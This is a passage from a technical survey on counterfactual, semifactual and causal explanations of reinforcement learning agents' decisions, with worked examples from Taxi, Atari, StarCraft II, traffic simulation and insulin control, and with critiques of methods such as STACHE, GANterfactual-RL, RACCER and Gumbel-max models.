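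Most of the methods edit the policy's input and run the policy on the edited version. So despite the problem's name, solving it does not usually yield a counterfactual in the strict sense of the traffic-light example, which held the chance terms of one episode fixed.

### A taxi with nine neighbours

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, solve the problem exactly for states made up of discrete features. One of their examples is Taxi, a standard test task on a grid of five rows and five columns. The taxi has to collect a passenger from one of four landmarks, R, G, Y or B, and deliver them to another. The state consists of the taxi's row $x$ and column $y$, the passenger's location $P$ (a landmark or inside the taxi) and the destination $D$. The distance between two states is

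$$d(s,s') = |x-x'| + |y-y'| + \mathbb{1}[P \neq P'] + \mathbb{1}[D \neq D']$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

The taxi is at R, in the top left corner, and the passenger is waiting there to go to Y. The trained agent picks the passenger up. Nine states lie at distance 1:

| Change | Number of states | Does the action change? |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi one row down or one column to the right | 2 | In both |
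| Passenger at G, Y or B, or already in the taxi | 4 | In all four |
| Destination R, G or B | 3 | In one |

The last column follows from Elashkin and Grumberg's finding that the agent keeps its action in only three connected states, which differ only in the destination. These must be the real state and two of its neighbours, so the agent would act differently in the other seven.

Six of these changes make sense because they leave nobody at the taxi's location. The seventh is odd because it changes the destination, which should not affect whether to collect a passenger. The new destination is probably R, which would mean that the passenger has already arrived. The episode ends at that point, so the agent never has to act in that state and is not trained to act sensibly there.

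STACHE uses breadth-first search to find the nearest states in which the agent would act differently. It queries the policy on every neighbour of the real state, then on the neighbours of those where the action stays the same, and continues outwards. The connected states with the same action form the *robustness region*, and the states outside it that are nearest to the real state are the minimal counterfactuals. The search doesn't need access to the network's weights.

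A faster version checks the states closest to the current one first and stops once it has checked every state at the shortest distance where the action changes. This helps only if that distance is short. With 30 yes-or-no features, 30 states differ from the current one in one feature, but 142,506 differ in five.

### Drawing a new frame

Searching for a small change pixel by pixel can produce an *adversarial example*, an image whose changes are too small to notice but still alter the network's output. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, point out that the agent can assign a high probability to the target action when given such an image. They therefore train networks to generate whole Atari frames and search only among the frames these networks can produce.

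Their method needs access to the inside of the agent's network and uses up to 25 million frames of play:

1. Run the frame through the agent up to its last hidden layer, which outputs 256 numbers, and compress these into a point $z_0$ with 128 coordinates.
2. Starting from $z_0$, adjust the point $z$ step by step to reduce $\|z - z_0\|^2 + \log\big(1 - \pi(z,a')\big)$, where $\pi(z,a')$ is the probability of the target action at that point.
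3. Convert the final point into a full set of action probabilities.
4. Give these probabilities and a 16-number summary of the original frame to a generator, which draws the new frame.

If the summary revealed the agent's action, the generator could ignore the new probabilities and redraw the original frame. To prevent this, training adjusts the summary until another network can no longer predict the action from it.

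The formula in step 2 can produce a larger change than is needed to change the action. Raising the probability of $a'$ from 0.6 to 0.99 lowers the logarithm by 3.7, so the search can increase the squared distance by up to 3.7 to achieve this, even though the action has already changed at 0.6.

The method also never checks whether the finished picture makes the agent choose $a'$. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, ran the agents on such pictures and found that only 17% to 28% did. Their own method sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose in them. It then translates a frame from one group to another, much as other software turns pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. It needs only the frames and actions, and it trains a generator $G$ to minimize

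$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log D(a' \mid G(s,a'))\big] + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|s - G(G(s,a'),a)\big\|_1$$

$D$ is a second network that learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict the agent's action. The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ falls as the generated frames become more realistic, and the $\lambda_{cls}$ term falls as $D$ becomes more confident that the agent would choose $a'$. The $\lambda_{rec}$ term is small if translating the frame to $a'$ and back to $a$ restores the original.

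| Agent | Agent takes the target action: Olson et al. | Agent takes the target action: Huber et al. | Pixel values unchanged: Olson et al. | Pixel values unchanged: Huber et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual rewards | 28% | 59% | 33% | 73% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% | 32% | 70% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% | 32% | 45% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% | 89% | 97% |
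| Space Invaders, cannot see its own cannon | 17% | 53% | 94% | 96% |

Huber and colleagues' method does better throughout, but it still fails more than half the time for two of the five agents. One likely reason is that $D$ only imitates the agent, so $D$ can match a frame to the intended action even when the agent would choose a different one. Running the agent on each new frame would identify these failures so that they can be discarded.

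Huber and colleagues prepare the training data by leaving out randomly chosen actions, removing duplicate frames and balancing the number of frames per action. Without these steps, the success rate for the first Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

A generated frame that changes the agent's action can suggest what the agent was responding to. In one Pac-Man scene, the agent does not take the shortest path to a pill. In the generated frame, a ghost is gone and the agent heads straight for the pill, which suggests that it had been avoiding the ghost. In a Space Invaders example, the generator moves the cannon for the normal agent but leaves it in place for the agent that cannot see the cannon.

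These agents normally receive four consecutive frames, which show how things move, but Huber and colleagues generate one frame and copy it four times, so everything appears to stand still. The missing motion, rather than the edit, may cause some of the changes in action.

### Why nearby states can be far away

The average difference in pixel values between the original and generated frames was under 1% for both methods and all five agents. This is weak evidence that the changes were small in ways that matter to the agent, because most of a game frame is background. Removing a ghost may change the agent's next move, yet it alters far fewer pixels than a slight change in wall colour, which alters thousands and may not matter at all.

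Counting changed features has a different drawback, which is that it ignores how hard each change is for the agent to make. In the taxi example, putting the passenger inside the taxi, putting the passenger at G and making the destination B each change one feature, so all three resulting states are at distance 1 from the real state. Picking up the passenger takes one action, but moving the passenger to G and returning to R takes a long drive, and no action can change the destination.

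Gajcin (2025), in *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the distance between two states should depend on the actions needed to get from one to the other, and on how likely those actions are to succeed. If a farmer asks about a poor tomato harvest, planting beans instead would change only one feature, but it would mean going back to the start of the season. Watering more yesterday is a closer alternative. A rejected loan applicant could become rich enough through a single action, buying a lottery ticket, but that is very unlikely to work. AIhub's *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), an interview with Gajcin, shows a chess position that closely resembles the original but can't be reached from it through legal moves.

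In two small grid tasks, Gajcin searched for sequences of actions leading to the states that GANterfactual-RL had generated, and found one in fewer than 5% of cases. The search could have missed some sequences, but probably not enough to change the conclusion that few of these states can be reached.

Whether it matters that a state can't occur depends on the question. An investigator who wants to find out which inputs a policy responds to may have good reason to test such a state, and STACHE deliberately includes them. The risk, as with marginal Shapley values, is that the investigator may learn nothing about the network's normal behaviour from its response to an impossible input. But an explanation of what the agent would do in other situations it might face has to use states it can reach.

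### Searching through the agent's possible paths

Gajcin's method, RACCER, searches over sequences of actions instead of editing a state. It runs each sequence in a simulator and looks for states in which the agent would choose $a'$. Among these, it prefers the one with the lowest value of

$$L = \alpha\,T + \beta\,(1 - F) + \gamma\,(1 - C)$$

$T$ is the number of actions in the sequence divided by the maximum allowed, which is five in the experiments. $F$, called fidelity, measures how likely the policy is to take those actions. $C$ is the probability that the sequence leads to a state where the agent chooses $a'$, estimated from ten simulated runs. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are all 1.

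Suppose one state is one action away, with $F = 0.3$ and $C = 0.1$. Its loss is 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.8. Another state is two actions away, with $F = 0.3$ and $C = 0.8$, so its loss is 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1.3. RACCER selects the more distant state because the agent is much more likely to reach it.

The original version, RACCER-HTS, builds a tree of possible futures. Two faster versions use an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best sequences. They treat the three criteria as separate goals, so they need no weights and can return several explanations. RACCER-Advance searches forward from the present state. RACCER-Rewind starts up to five steps earlier and searches for a different past, including different chance events, that would have led to $a'$. This resembles the backtracking interpretation of counterfactuals, which holds the laws fixed and changes the earlier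 circumstances.

Gajcin compared RACCER with a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to lists of features:

| Task | Possible states, GANterfactual-RL | Possible states, RACCER-Advance | Questions answered, GANterfactual-RL | Questions answered, RACCER-Advance | Seconds per question, RACCER-Advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a frozen lake | 100% | 100% | 69% | 81% | 3 |
| Shooting a dragon on a grid | 32% | 100% | 18% | 80% | 6 |
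| Motorway driving | 100% | 100% | 66% | 100% | 497 |
| Growing tomatoes | 50% | 100% | 26% | 32% | 99 |

RACCER's states are always possible because they come from the simulator. GANterfactual-RL's 100% score in the driving task is weaker evidence that its states are possible, because the only check was that every feature lay between 0 and 1, so a state with two cars in the same place would have passed. Once trained, GANterfactual-RL takes a few milliseconds per question, while RACCER-HTS could take up to an hour in the two larger tasks.

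Fidelity never averaged more than 0.32 in these tasks. Gajcin considers this unsurprising, because reaching a state where the agent acts differently often means departing from its usual behaviour. Fidelity is a questionable measure for agents that learn Q-values. RACCER converts these values into probabilities with the same exponential formula as SARFA, so Q-values of 9 and 8 become 0.73 and 0.27, even though the agent always takes the higher-valued action. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the best policy, but it would reduce the 0.27 to less than 0.0001.

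A reachable state can also differ from the original in many ways at once. If a different past leaves the car in another lane, at another speed and behind another vehicle, an investigator can't tell which of these differences changed the agent's action. The investigator can find out by restoring the original features one at a time, but the resulting states may no longer be reachable.

### "Even if" explanations

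A *semifactual* describes a change that would not have made a difference. For example, even if the road had been empty, the car would have braked at the red light. STACHE's robustness region is a collection of semifactuals. In the taxi example, the agent would have picked up the passenger even if the passenger had wanted to go somewhere else.

A semifactual that changes the state only slightly is weak, because nobody would be surprised that the car still brakes if the light is one shade darker. In supervised learning, researchers therefore often look for the most distant input with the same output. Gajcin's SGRL instead uses RACCER's evolutionary search to find reachable states in which the agent still avoids a given action $a'$. The search favours short paths that the policy is likely to take and paths on which something unexpected happens. It also favours sequences of actions that often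 lead to states where the agent does choose $a'$, because avoiding $a'$ is then more informative.

SGRL answered at least 99% of the questions in each of the four tasks, while S-GEN, a method from supervised learning, answered between 73% and 80%. S-GEN was faster in the driving and farm tasks, but only about 40% of the states it generated in the farm task were possible when it had to produce several explanations at once. SGRL's high success rate is partly due to the question, because many states can lead the agent to a different action. For example, an agent that uses six actions equally often avoids any given action in five out of six states.

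A semifactual can make an important feature look irrelevant. In the earlier two-camera example, the car would have braked even if one camera had shown a green light. The smallest counterfactual avoids this mistake because it has to change both images.

### Two hundred and fifty actions

CitiBikes simulates part of New York's bike-sharing system. At each step, the agent chooses a station to take bikes from, a station to send them to and how many to move, up to ten. With five stations, this gives 5 × 5 × 10 = 250 actions, compared with at most seven in the other tasks.

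Gajcin asked why the agent had not taken one of the four actions it used most often. RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind found a state for each of 100 decisions, but every state was five actions away, the maximum allowed. The average certainty was 0.00, so repeating the same actions almost never led to a state where the agent chose the target action. Gajcin suspects that, with so many actions available, the agent chooses any particular one in few states. SGRL also had trouble finding states where the agent kept exactly the same action. The forward version succeeded for 93% of decisions and the backward version for 64%.

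Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, returned to this simulation to compare four methods in EARL, their software library. They made the question easier by accepting any change of action:

| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER-HTS | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions explained | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
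| Training beforehand | 50,000 seconds | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under 0.001 seconds | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Features changed | 69% | 31% | 57% | 59% |
| Possible states | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The state has 38 features, so even RACCER-HTS changes about 12 of them, which makes for a long explanation of why the agent moved some bikes. Each method also returned only one explanation per decision, although RACCER-Advance and RACCER-Rewind can return several.

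The 82% for GANterfactual-RL compares with 39% in Gajcin's earlier study. The earlier study fixed the target action but also used a different reward, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. Both studies checked only that no station's bikes, rentals or shortages exceeded its capacity, so a generated state could increase the total number of bikes and still pass.

Accepting any other action makes the search easier but can produce trivial answers, such as a state in which the agent moves eight bikes instead of seven. Requiring one exact action out of 250 is too strict. For continuous actions, Gajcin suggests accepting a range, and the same idea could work here. For example, if the question is why the agent sent no bikes to station 3, any action that sends some there could count.

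### When a change of action does not give a reason

If several changes are equally small, a program that returns only one of them can mislead. For the taxi at R, it might report that the agent would have acted differently if the passenger had been at B. That is true, but B has no special importance. Reporting all seven changes, grouped by feature, would show that the action depends on whether the taxi and the passenger are in the same place.

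A small change can also reveal a flaw in the policy. In MiniGrid, a navigation task in an empty room, Elashkin and Grumberg found a state in which the agent moves forward but would turn right if it were one square higher. "It moved forward because it was not one square higher" is a correct counterfactual, but it hardly explains the action. The robustness region contained only two states, compared with 16 for the same action elsewhere in the room, so they conclude that the policy is brittle there.

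The size of the region of states in which an agent keeps its action doesn't show on its own whether the agent has a fault. In a Taxi state where the agent should pick up the passenger at R, an untrained agent drove into a wall, and its region contained nine states. A trained agent's region contained only three, because a pickup should depend on exact positions. In another Taxi state, a half-trained agent drove away from the passenger and would have changed its action after any single change in what it saw. The fully trained agent drove south towards the passenger, and its region contained 125 states, a quarter of all possible states. An investigator has to know which features should matter before calling a small region a fault.

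Even the fully trained agent's action can change for no important reason. In that last state, the passenger is four rows down and one column to the left, and one of the smallest changes makes the agent go west instead of south. The taxi has to go both south and west, so the change may show only how the network breaks a tie between equally short routes. To distinguish a harmless tie from a fragile decision, the investigator needs to compare the returns of the two actions.

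## Tracing an action to its consequences

A passenger who asks why the car braked instead of driving on may find it more useful to hear that driving on would have risked a collision than to learn which pixels showed the red light. To give that answer, an investigator has to follow each action's effects through the environment.

### A graph with actions on its arrows

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, introduced the *action influence model*, a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building a base and destroying the opponent's. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train a marine or attack, and nine variables describe the state. The number of depots and barracks affects the number of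 the agent's units only when it trains a marine, so the equation applies to that action alone:

$$\text{units} \leftarrow F_{\text{train marine}}(\text{depots}, \text{barracks})$$

People who know the game draw the arrows. A regression then fits the equations to steps recorded during the agent's training, and each step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the arrows from that action to the variables that earn reward. More depots allow more units, and more units destroy more of the enemy's units and buildings. If a chain is long, the method reports only the variable that the action changes directly, the last variables before the reward, and the reward variables.

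To explain why the agent did not build barracks, the method compares the agent's actual state with a constructed one in which building barracks would have been the better choice. In the published example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and it has destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 buildings. The constructed state has 3 depots and is otherwise identical. The explanation is therefore that the agent was aiming for more depots, with the goal of destroying more units and buildings.

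This answer doesn't show what building barracks would have led to, because the numbers of destroyed units and buildings are the same in both states. The source of the 3 is also unclear. The formal definition simulates only the variables downstream of the barracks, which don't include the number of depots, so that number should have stayed at 1. The accompanying text treats 3 as an optimal value.

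Madumal and colleagues tested the equations by using them to predict the agent's next action. They calculated how much each action would change the variable it affects and predicted that the agent would take the action with the largest change. Accuracy was 94.7% in StarCraft II but at most 56.9% for BipedalWalker, a simulated robot whose continuous actions the method cannot handle properly. In a study with 120 people, the explanations helped participants predict what the agent would do next.

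### What an action makes possible

*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up from the same group, points out that these equations describe the environment, so they can show why an action is a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The new method adds a small decision tree that imitates the agent's policy, with one leaf for each action.

It also adds a recurrent neural network that predicts which later action the current one will enable. This idea came from 240 explanations that 30 people wrote after watching the StarCraft II agent. Many of the explanations mentioned a future action, for example that the agent built barracks so it could train soldiers. The earlier method would explain that the agent trains a marine to have more units and destroy the enemy. The new one would add that the agent has fewer units than it needs and that training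 a marine makes an attack possible.

To answer "why not" questions, the method moves a value just past a split in the tree. In one example, an agent with 3 barracks builds a depot, and the method's answer is that the agent would have built barracks if it had 1.99 of them. The reader has to interpret this as "two or fewer".

The table shows how often each model predicted the agent's next action. For action influence models, it gives the best of three types of regression.

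| Task | State variables | Actions | Action influence model | Distal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 9 | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The improvement is unsurprising, because the tree learns directly from the agent's actions, whereas the equations learn only how the environment changes. To predict an action from them, the rule assumes that the agent prefers the biggest change. As with CausalXRL, neither accuracy figure shows whether the causal arrows are correct.

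### Learning the chain from experience

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the graph from the agent's experience and allow continuous actions, although people still have to choose the variables. Every arrow runs from a current state variable or action, $u_i$, to a variable at the next step, $v_j$. The software draws an arrow if $u_i$ still helps to predict $v_j$ when all the other current variables, $u_{-i}$, are known:

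$$u_i \rightarrow v_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

The resulting graph covers all actions at once. To find out which arrows matter for a particular action, a neural network gives each state variable that affects $v_j$ an influence weight:

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i^{\top} q^j)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'}^{\top} q^j)}$$

The vector $k_i$ belongs to the state variable, and $q^j$ depends on the action. Suppose two variables have products $k_i^{\top} q^j$ of 2 and 0. Their weights are 0.79 and 0.11, so a threshold of 0.2 keeps only the arrow from the first. These weights don't depend on the state, so for a given action, an arrow that matters only in some situations is either always kept or always dropped.

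Yu and colleagues tested the method in a small artificial environment with known causes and many misleading correlations. It identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action gave 97.0%, and using the weights without first learning a graph gave 90.0%. In a StarCraft II task, the version without a graph treated game time as the main cause of the number of depots, because the agent kept building depots as the game went on.

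To explain an action, the software simulates the most likely next few steps, joins the graphs for those steps and finds every path from the current state to a reward. For a lunar lander with adjustable engines, Yu and colleagues learned the graph from 150,000 recorded steps. In a four-step chain, firing the engines changes the lander's horizontal, vertical and rotational speeds. Those speeds change its angle and its distance from the landing site, which affect the reward. The physics is right, but the chain doesn't explain why the agent chose one engine setting over another.

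The graph shows no cause for the lander coming to rest. Yu and colleagues say that the recorded flights contained too few opportunities to learn one, but they also conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration for the policy. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an arrow missing for lack of data is not evidence about the agent's aims.

In Yu and colleagues' StarCraft II example, the agent increases its depots from 7 to 11, then builds barracks, and has 6 marines four steps later. They explain that the agent built the depots to be allowed to build barracks and to support more marines. But barracks require only one depot, and the agent already had seven. The causal chain shows that marines depend on depots in general, but not that these six marines depended on the four new depots. To test that, an investigator has to simulate a different action and compare the results, which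 their method also allows.

### Running the alternative

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets people request such comparisons in plain language. One language model selects an explanation tool, and others write code, check it and describe the results. GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its instructions included a few examples.

Their test system has four connected water tanks and two pumps. Every 20 seconds, the agent sets the pumps' voltages to keep the lower two tanks at their target levels. A user can ask about three kinds of alternative:

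- **Different actions:** for example, holding pump 1 at 2.5 volts for some time.
- **Different behaviour:** for example, controlling the pumps more cautiously.
- **A different policy:** for example, an on-off controller, for which a language model writes the code.

In the examples, each alternative runs from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds, and then the original policy resumes. This separates the effect of the change from the effect of using another controller for the rest of the episode.

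For more cautious or more aggressive behaviour, the software calculates new voltages $a^{\text{new}}$ from the original ones $a^{\text{prev}}$:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(a_t^{\text{prev}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}})$$

Suppose the original voltage jumps from 4 to 6 and stays there. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the new voltage rises gradually, to 4.6, 5.02 and 5.31. With $\alpha = 1.5$, it overshoots to 7, falls to 5.5 and then rises to 6.25. The formula adjusts voltages that the agent chose for the original water levels, so it does not respond to the levels that the new voltages produce, as a controller that was actually more cautious would.

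In one example, the level in the first tank initially moved away from its target, and the user asked what would have happened if the agent had done the opposite. In the simulation, the opposite behaviour reduced this movement in the first tank but increased it in the second, and made control worse overall. If the simulator is accurate, this is a concrete reason to prefer the agent's action.

### The smallest change that would have helped

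Instead of asking the user for an alternative, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for one. They look for a sequence of actions $a'$ that starts in the same state, earns a higher return than the original sequence $a$, and differs from it as little as possible. They measure the difference as

$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{|a_i - a_i'|}{|a_i| + \delta}$$

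where $\delta$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each change counts in proportion to the original action. Raising an insulin dose from 0.02 to 0.03 units adds about 0.5 to the distance, while raising it from 0.20 to 0.21 adds only about 0.05. Giving a small dose where there was none can add much more, so the measure favours adjusting existing doses over adding new ones.

In their diabetes example, an agent sets a simulated patient's insulin dose every three minutes for an hour, with a total reward of 12.8. The best alternative shown has a total reward of 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, equivalent to changing each of about 20 doses by just under 6%. This alternative also follows a rule that the patient must receive 0.03 units whenever their blood glucose is below 100 mg/dL. The software enforces such rules by using a fixed policy in the restricted states and searching for better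 actions only in the others.

Dong and colleagues train a new policy to maximize $G - \lambda D$, where $G$ is the total reward and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing the actions. This objective no longer guarantees an improvement. In the insulin example, the alternative gains 0.9 at a distance of 1.13, so it scores higher than the original sequence only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.80. If $\lambda$ is very small, the search could choose bigger changes than necessary.

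*Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (Dong, AIhub, 2025) reports that the method found better action sequences in "over 50–80%" of test cases across diabetes control and Lunar Lander. Some of the improvement may be luck, because chance events can differ between runs. Even rerunning the original policy can beat the recorded result, so a fair comparison has to hold chance events fixed. The method also shows only how the treatment could have gone better, not why the agent chose the original doses.

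A related method, COUNTERPOL, finds the smallest change to a whole policy that would achieve a chosen return. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) suggests adapting it to explain patterns of behaviour instead of returns. Its example is a music service that plays the same song for 10% of requests. Each choice may be reasonable on its own, so tracing the consequences of a single choice would not reveal the problem.

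### When other agents react

The consequences of a driving decision also depend on what other drivers do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, which needs a model that can simulate how the traffic might develop but no causal graph. In the paper's main example, another car cuts in front of an automated car and slows down, and the automated car changes lanes. CEMA starts from a point before the lane change, simulates 100 possible continuations and records whether the automated car changes lanes in each.

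CEMA finds the purpose of the lane change by comparing the average rewards in the runs with and without it. The largest difference is in travel time, so the explanation is that the car changed lanes to arrive sooner. CEMA finds what prompted the lane change by training a simple classifier to predict it from the other vehicles' behaviour. The classifier gives high weight to the other car being slower and decelerating.

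Comparing average rewards can mislead if the car's choice depends on how the simulated traffic develops. Suppose the car ahead slows down in half of the runs, and the automated car changes lanes only in those. It then takes 22 seconds to arrive, whereas staying behind would have taken 30. In the other runs, it stays in its lane and takes 20 seconds. The average time is therefore 2 seconds longer with a lane change, even though changing lanes saved 8 seconds. CEMA largely avoids this problem when identifying the purpose of the lane change, because it goes back only to just before the change, which gives the simulated runs little time to diverge before the car's choice. To identify what prompted the change, it goes back one action further.

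With 20 vehicles and 180 features, CEMA still found the same main causes. The results also changed little when Gyevnar and colleagues ran only a few simulations or made the predictions of other drivers' behaviour more random. However, the automated car in these tests used a planner that searches through simulated futures, not a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The explanations were based on the planner's own predictions of other drivers, so they could correctly describe its reasons even if those predictions were wrong.

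### How errors grow with the horizon

Small errors in a learned model can become large after several steps. If a car brakes at 4 metres per second squared but the model predicts 4.4, the predicted position is wrong by 0.2 metres after one second and 0.8 metres after two. More generally, suppose the model adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and the environment multiplies any existing error by at most $L$. After $H$ steps, the error is at most

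$$e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$$

If $L = 1$, this limit is $10\varepsilon$ after 10 steps and $20\varepsilon$ after 20. If $L = 1.2$, it is about $26\varepsilon$ after 10 steps and $187\varepsilon$ after 20. If $L = 0.8$, it never exceeds $5\varepsilon$, because the environment dampens old errors faster than new ones build up. The policy can increase the error further, since a small error in the predicted position may make the simulated car brake where the real one would drive on. The two episodes can then differ completely.

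Yu and colleagues used simulated runs of 1 to 10 steps when training agents with their model. They trained five copies of the model to reduce the effect of its uncertainty. An investigator could also compare the copies' predictions and end the explanation where the predictions start to diverge.

A model is usually least reliable for actions the agent rarely took, which are often the ones people ask about. In StarCraft II, workers collect the resources that pay for everything else, but Yu and colleagues' graph has no arrow from workers to money because the agent hadn't experimented enough with building them. If someone asked why the agent didn't build more workers, the model's explanation would leave out their main benefit and make the agent's choice look reasonable.

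Simulating only the most likely future can also hide the reason for an action. In the earlier traffic-light example, the most likely result of driving through a red light is no collision and a reward of −1, but the average reward is −3.7. An explanation based on that future would leave out the collision risk, which accounts for most of the difference.

### Connecting a perception to the consequence

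An explanation that starts from an action does not show which perception led to it. An investigator can connect the two by changing the observation, recording the new action and then comparing the consequences of both actions. Let $s$ be the true state, $o$ the actual observation and $o'$ the altered one. For a policy without memory, the effect of the perception on the expected return is

$$q^{\pi}(s, \pi(o)) - q^{\pi}(s, \pi(o'))$$

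In the traffic-light example, this is the 3.33 by which a correct reading raises the average reward at a red light.

The investigator has to use Q-values for the true state. If glare makes a red light look green to the agent, it may estimate the value of driving on at 0.82 when the true value is −3.7. An explanation that uses the agent's estimate repeats this mistake.

An attribution score cannot replace testing whether the action changes. In the earlier two-camera example, removing one image changes neither the action nor the outcome, even though each image has a Shapley value of 0.25 for braking. Multiplying that value by 3.33 would suggest that each camera is worth about 0.83 in reward.

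Two separate explanations don't establish a causal chain either. In the tank example, TalkToAgent shows that the second tank's distance from its target has the most influence on pump 1. A separate forecast shows that the agent first reduces this distance and later brings both tanks closer to their targets. But neither tool changes the agent's reading of the second tank and simulates what happens next.

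The distal method combines the agent's inputs with a causal chain, but it can hide the agent's mistakes. It takes the features that the decision tree uses to predict an action and removes any that are not on the action's path to a reward. This makes sense if the tree picked up a coincidence, but if the agent relies on an irrelevant feature, the method removes the feature that explains the action. In the Amidar experiment, changing the displayed score altered how well the agent played, even though the display had no effect on the game. A graph of the game's rules would have no path from the display to a reward, so the method would leave the display out of the explanation.

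The formula also assumes that the altered observation affects only one action. If the agent remembers the false reading, or the glare lasts for several frames, later actions may change as well. Comparing the consequences of the first action would miss those changes, so the investigator has to run the rest of the episode with the altered observations.

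## Separating the agent's choice from chance in a single episode

A car can take either of two roads to its destination, and it arrives on time half the time on each. On one trip, it takes the left-hand road and arrives late. To tell whether the choice or bad luck was to blame, an investigator has to know what would have happened on the right-hand road that day, which cannot be inferred from the success rates.

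### Two roads and three histories

At least three different worlds would produce the same success rates:

- Storms block both roads on half of all days. The car would also have been late on the right road.
- Roadworks close exactly one road each day, chosen at random. The car would have been on time on the right road.
- Each road has its own accidents, unrelated to those on the other. The car would have had an even chance.

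The car takes only one road per trip, so its records look the same in all three worlds. More trips would only confirm the 50%, as would an experiment that chose the road by coin toss. The investigator would need information about the road not taken, for example from a traffic camera. The difference matters only for explaining a particular trip. It doesn't matter for training the agent, because switching roads gains nothing on average in any of the three worlds.

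The success rates do set limits. Suppose the chosen action succeeds with probability $p$ and the alternative with probability $q$. If the chosen action failed, then

$$\max\left(0, \frac{q-p}{1-p}\right) \;\le\; P(\text{alternative would have succeeded}) \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{q}{1-p}\right)$$

With $p = q = 0.5$, the limits are 0 and 1, so we can't infer anything about that trip from the success rates. If the right road succeeded 90% of the time, the limits would be 0.8 and 1, and the choice of road would deserve most of the blame.

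*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no measure of how well a learned model fits the observed outcomes can identify what the same chance events would have led to under another action. One of its examples uses random noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, as gusts pushing a drone might be. A model can rotate each gust by 180 degrees when the drone's command changes and still perfectly predict the distribution of outcomes for every command. If the drone drifted 2 metres east, this model implies that it would have drifted 2 metres west under the other command, while an equally accurate model without the rotation implies that it would still have drifted east.

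### Assuming a form for chance

One response is to choose a rule for how chance carries over from one action to another. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, start from an example with four possible next states:

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
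| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

State 2 occurred. Suppose chance is a random number between 0 and 1, and each state occupies a part of that interval whose length equals its probability. If the states are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, and the alternative action would have led to state 3. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the probabilities are the same, but the alternative action would have led to state 4.

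State 3 is a strange answer, because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves state 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. If state $i$ occurred, the alternative could have led to state $j$ instead only if the alternative multiplies the probability of $j$ by a larger factor than the probability of $i$. Only state 4 meets this condition here.

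The *Gumbel-max model* satisfies this condition. It gives each possible next state a random bonus $g_j$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and selects the state with the highest total:

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \,\{\log p_j + g_j\}$$

To answer a counterfactual question, the software draws many sets of bonuses, keeps those that reproduce the observed state, and replaces the probabilities $p_j$ with the alternative action's probabilities. In the example, state 2 occurs again with probability 0.77, and state 4 occurs instead with probability 0.23.

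The two roads have the same outcome probabilities, so the car would certainly have been late on the other road too. Whenever there are only two outcomes, stability gives the lower limit in the formula above, which means attributing as much of a failure to bad luck as the probabilities allow. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that the assumption cannot be tested with data.

The answer also depends on how the investigator defines the states. If "late on the left road" and "late on the right road" are separate states, the bonuses for the right-road states did not affect the recorded trip. The Gumbel-max model then gives the right road an even chance of success, although nothing about the roads has changed.

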